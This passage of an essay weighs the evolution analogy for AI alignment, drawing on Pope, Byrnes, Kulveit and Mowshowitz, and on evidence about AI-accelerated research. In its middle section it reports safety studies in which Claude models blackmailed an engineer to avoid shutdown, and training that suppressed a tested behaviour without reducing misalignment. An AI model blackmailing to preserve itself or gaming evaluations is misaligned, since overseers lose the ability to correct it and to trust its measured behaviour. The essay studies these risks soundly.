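The tiger is the better example of a hidden flaw, because a pug's trouble breathing is easy to hear. In the same exchange, a critic objected that listing possible hidden flaws is not enough. The critic argued that training favours simple solutions, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the simplest solution that fits the data is a bad one. The staff member found this somewhat hopeful but maintained that developers don't know how to choose the right data. Breeding weakens the claim that an outer optimizer cannot shape goals, because breeders do shape them. It offers less reassurance about faults that stay hidden until the animal, or the AI, is too powerful to correct.

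### A designer who leaves

Byrnes accepts Pope's objection that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he keeps part of the old worry by replacing evolution with an intelligent designer. In his story, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn and writes their innate drives by hand, including a dislike of pain, so that they avoid injury, and an enjoyment of sweet food, especially when hungry. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design. Once they behave roughly as fitness requires, although none of them has heard of fitness, she goes away for 100,000 years.

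If a designer had given humans their drives, tested how they behaved, and come back today, she would find people taking Ozempic because they don't like the hunger she gave them. She would find them satisfying a drive to explore by wandering through video games indoors, and some caring intensely about the position of Jupiter. People would still have the drives she designed, but her tests could not have shown how they would act on them after inventing so many new options.

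Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised if people one day replaced DNA with another molecule, and that AI programmers may be similarly surprised by their systems. He doesn't insist that Ev has failed. She might be delighted or appalled, depending on what she had meant by fitness, and there is no right answer because she is fictional.

The story keeps most of Pope's mechanism, since Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime stands for training. Blind selection can't be the cause of the trouble in it, because Ev chooses every reward for a good reason. The remaining worry is about learners that keep changing their own situation. Byrnes expects advanced AI to go on learning after its release, as adults do. It would then be learning from circumstances it had partly created, under rewards its designers had chosen for earlier ones. Pope's distinction between two training runs would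 not be very reassuring in that case, because the AI would in effect be starting a new run without its designers.

One objection is that evolution was not a clever designer. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks aliens observing early humans could have predicted that their civilized descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. Byrnes hopes programmers will show more foresight than evolution did, but he thinks such predictions look easier in hindsight. He also thinks some developers are already proposing drives that would obviously be dangerous.

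Byrnes takes another objection more seriously, which is that developers don't have to leave an AI unsupervised. They can test it before release, inspect its internal workings and check on it while it runs. Byrnes doubts that testing alone can give much confidence, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. But he agrees that continuous supervision would make a big difference, if people can keep up with what the AI is doing.

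Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, are optimistic partly because an agent can have preferences about things it can't do. Byrnes uses himself as an example of their view, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. An AI could similarly learn what people would want in situations that nobody can yet bring about. Byrnes questions whether the AI would stay motivated to act on those preferences once its ideas and options had changed. Experiments on trained models can test this, at least for small changes.

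### What experiments on trained models show

Pope made a prediction of this kind in 2023. He listed eight techniques for aligning models and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. One of the techniques was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers of the kind people rate highly. Pope expected that moving it to a new network design would require some retuning but not make it useless. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and suggested that researchers pick pairs at random and measure the interference. Mowshowitz considered the successes so far weak evidence, because the models had similar levels of ability and the dispute is about much more capable ones.

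Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a more direct test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good responses lowered the blackmail rate on one test from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. In another dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. This dataset's 3 million tokens, or pieces of text, worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

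The advice result supports Pope. Training the model to help other people with their dilemmas also improved its own conduct when it faced one. But training on close copies of the test produced the kind of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains that this training suppressed the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment on separate audits, so the test became a worse guide to the model's character. Kutasov and colleagues did improve results on those audits by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs.

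Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on the original evaluation. A model can score well there without becoming better in general, so the separate audits are more informative. Anthropic also reports continued improvement on its broader automated assessment.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the theoretical dispute. The researchers first trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave, and then on examples of aligned behaviour. Two models given the same examples could still adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares because, as in the maze with red doors, the same training examples were compatible with different goals. It also supports Pope because the researchers, unlike evolution,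 could influence which values the learner adopted by teaching it about them first.

The effects of training can also spread too widely. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* cites emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The essay notes that recent rewards rarely change people's personalities so dramatically. Human learning is therefore an imperfect replacement for evolution as an analogy for AI training.

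These experiments involve much smaller changes than the one in Byrnes's story. A model that moves from giving advice to facing a fictional dilemma has not invented new technology or remade the society around it, and its developers can still retrain it when an audit goes badly. In a related Anthropic project, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents proposed remedies for ten alignment failures. Anthropic cautions that its audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test is important because a model could learn during such training to pursue whatever scores well, including things its developers did not intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but does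 not conclude that the methods will work on much more capable systems.

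## What caused the human leap in ability, and whether AI would repeat it

Premise 2, that selection produced a general ability reaching far beyond the ancestral environment, accurately describes the outcome. But Byrnes points out that people 100,000 years ago made stone tools with much the same brains that people today use to make nuclear weapons. Better brains therefore cannot explain most of the progress since then, and whether AI would repeat the leap depends on what does explain it.

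### Learning that outlives the learner

Pope attributes the human leap in ability to culture. In his account, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly. Humans also teach part of what they have learned to the next generation, which can build on it.

He estimates how much difference this makes. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. A single brain then makes

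2 × 630 million ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

while selection makes one, a slight shift in the balance of genes. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting culture, that still leaves about 126,000 updates for every one made by selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The calculation treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equal amounts of progress. Pope thinks this understates his case, because a brain probably learns more from each update. But a generation of selection acts on a whole population and many genes at once, and much of what children learn is what their parents already knew. The figure of one part in 10,000 is also a guess. At one part in 100 million, culture would be only about 13 times faster. The estimate makes it plausible that culture far outpaced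 genes, but the figure of 100,000 is weak evidence by itself.

Pope thinks individual brains improved smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient. This made little difference until people could pass on enough for knowledge to accumulate. Progress then became very fast, although no brain had suddenly become much better. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to this accumulation. Over many generations, people expanded and improved the "training data" from which each new brain learns, one field after another, partly through science. On this view, a small change in the brain did not suddenly enable people to do astrophysics, so human history gives no reason to expect an AI to become much more general without new training data. This directly challenges Yudkowsky and Soares, who infer from the same history that intelligence has a simple core.

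The brain still matters, since a chimpanzee raised among books would not learn physics. Selection had to produce a brain that could learn from culture. But people with such brains needed many generations to develop the ability to reach the Moon, and premise 2 leaves those generations out.

### Other explanations of the leap

Pope's essay won a first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thought the prize would spread a misleading account of evolution, and he published a reply in 2023. He objects that animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Parents teach and offspring imitate, mothers transmit hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. He emphasises mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. About 10% of the neurons in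 two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. If monkeys could already copy so much from their parents, and passing on more learning would have been so valuable, Kulveit finds it suspicious that they didn't do it.

One commenter answered that these channels are far weaker than speech. A dam changes a young beaver's surroundings without teaching it anything, and imitation shows an animal how to do something but not why it works. The commenter proposed amending Pope's claim to say that animals do not keep *improving* what earlier generations learned. The amendment is sensible, but it changes the explanation, because animals would then lack more than a way to pass on what they learn.

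Kulveit suggests that culture was a new search process. At some point, ideas began to spread between brains faster than they died out. Variations of them then competed in a second kind of evolution, which ran on many brains at once and continued after those brains died. It found fire, language and specialised trade much sooner than genetic evolution could have. He imagines a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on such a string long before anyone found it. The leap would then have been sudden, and nobody could have predicted it by measuring how much parents could teach.

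He also warns against inferring the cause of the leap from the abilities of modern humans. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees, but genes have been adapting to culture for about ten thousand generations, so this capacity may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wolf ancestors were unusually docile.

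Kulveit does not claim to know which explanation is true. He says that Pope's argument requires us to understand the human leap, and that we don't. He thinks a sudden jump would be more likely if an AI could start a similar search.

### Whether AI training leaves anything unused

Pope argues that the leap was possible because so much learning had been going to waste, and that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the network they will use keeps what is learned. To copy evolution, they would have to train millions of tiny networks, delete each one, and make a small change to the training code after every round. OpenAI did experiment with the design of its 2023 model GPT-4 before the main run, but Pope doubts that all those experiments together used as much computing power as the run itself. He also cites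 a training method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than its outer loop. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Developers start each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste Pope finds in evolution. He answers that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last, so little is lost by starting over. If, for illustration, each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% of the newest model's total (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on).

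Kulveit still thinks AIs learn in an obviously inefficient way. As a test, he proposed explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model had retained it, as a person would. This loss is quite like the one Pope describes in animals, and it recurs in every conversation. Developers can recover some of what is lost by training later models on the output of earlier ones, which Pope says was already becoming popular in 2023. Pope makes a good case that training wastes little computing power, but he says less about what models could learn while people are using them.

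### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes makes a related objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He thinks progress requires people to generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that are true or useful, and keep building on those. Pope's argument is mostly about passing ideas on. Humans do this far more than other animals, and language models are already on the human side of that gap, so Pope expects no second leap. Byrnes replies that a model that can't select ideas and build on them by itself needs humans to do it, and that a model that could do all three might go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

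Byrnes's example of selection is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas are plausible and fit together. When he wrote in early 2025, AI systems that improved at mathematics relied on outside checkers such as Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. No such checker exists for economics, law or moral philosophy. People also accumulate corrections. Someone who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out. A language model at the time could correct itself within a conversation, but the correction did not change its weights.

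Byrnes also wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date. It now is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases, and most of the rest were general proofs. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. It also announced that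 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain computing problems take, is false.

These results show that AI can generate new mathematical ideas and pick out good ones. They also suggest it can judge a proof without a formal checker. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, yet by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn just three proofs and repaired 14. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI may have trained the model with a checker and published its prompts for only ten proofs.

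There is less evidence of accumulation. A model can solve hundreds of separate problems without learning anything from one that helps with the next. OpenAI describes the later manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them, so people were still doing part of the work of accumulation. Byrnes had said that the public models of his time lacked the full combination, not that they had no judgement of their own. The newer proofs show that AI has since come closer to that combination in mathematics, the field where checking is easiest, but they do not show whether it can do without human judgement in economics or philosophy.

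### Two other routes to fast progress

Pope describes two ways that very fast progress could still happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. AIs could also seek out their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expects neither to produce as large a jump as culture did, and he thinks developers can study both in existing systems before either becomes dangerous.

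Mowshowitz finds both routes very similar to culture, because people also work out how to train other people and prepare better material for them to learn from. He expects research to accelerate by orders of magnitude if AI can do a human researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies. Farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries. If AI went from assisting researchers to vast superintelligence within a few years, Mowshowitz would call that a sharp enough left turn.

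Byrnes distinguishes AI research from the kind of learning that transformed human life. Early humans became far more capable with the brains they had, whereas an AI that designs a better AI is like an early human who breeds more intelligent descendants. He also rejects the idea that the amount of new data limits how capable an AI can become, because some scientists learn much more than others from the same number of measurements.

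There is now direct evidence about the first route. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had historically, and would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic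 in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the growth rate of AI ability may require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Ability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of training methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because easy discoveries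 run out sooner when research goes faster.

Even a tenfold gain is far smaller than Pope's estimate for culture, and the acceleration so far fits his prediction of a less abrupt change. But he was predicting the whole process, which may have only begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The sharp bend Pope described would come later. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

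The METR findings are evidence for fast AI progress, but that evidence doesn't depend on the evolution analogy or strengthen it. AI is speeding up the work of the people who design and train it, and nothing like this happened in human prehistory.

METR's measurements also do not show whether alignment would survive, because they were measurements of capability. Pope listed capability advances that he expected alignment techniques to survive, but many of them only made training cheaper or more stable, for instance by using less precise arithmetic. He considers such choices neutral with respect to values, but not the choice of training data. He therefore thinks the second route is riskier, because an AI that keeps refining its own data could drift away from what humans want. If AI research produces a much more capable system, alignment techniques will face a change unlike any on Pope's list,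 so Mowshowitz's objection about similar levels of ability still applies.

### How much evidence remains

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then we have no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to prevent fuel fires, but they can learn nothing about fuel fires from this company.

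Mowshowitz replies that evidence does not work this way. He imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop through steady gains and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He thinks it would be crazy for this not to change our expectations about AI. His example changes both the speed of progress and people's goals, and only the speed bears on whether abilities will jump, but his reasoning holds for speed alone. If a gradual history would have made a sudden jump in AI seem less likely, then the sudden human leap we observe must make such a jump seem at least a little more likely.

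Pope's conditional is valid for someone who is certain of both of its conditions. Kulveit doubts the first and Byrnes doubts the second, and an example with invented numbers shows how much such doubts matter. Suppose you initially give a 20% chance to the thesis that AI abilities will make a sudden leap. You think a human record like ours had a probability of 0.6 if the thesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the thesis after seeing the record is

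(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

A gradual history would have lowered it to 11%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance, independent of the thesis, that Pope is right about both conditions. This is about what you would get from being 70% confident in each separately. If he is right, the record had a probability of 0.6 whether or not the thesis is true. Its probability if the thesis is false is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the result becomes

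0.12 / (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

| Chance that Pope is right about both conditions | Probability of the record if the thesis is false | Probability of the thesis after seeing the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 21% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 20% |

The title of Pope's essay claims too much, because only complete certainty would reduce the evidence to zero. At 90% confidence, though, the remaining evidence is so weak that ignoring it would hardly change a forecast. Kulveit's objections are a good reason to be less confident than that, because several explanations of the human leap are still plausible and they differ on whether AI could repeat it. The 0.6 and 0.2 are harder to defend than the arithmetic, since nobody can rerun human history to see how often such a leap occurs.
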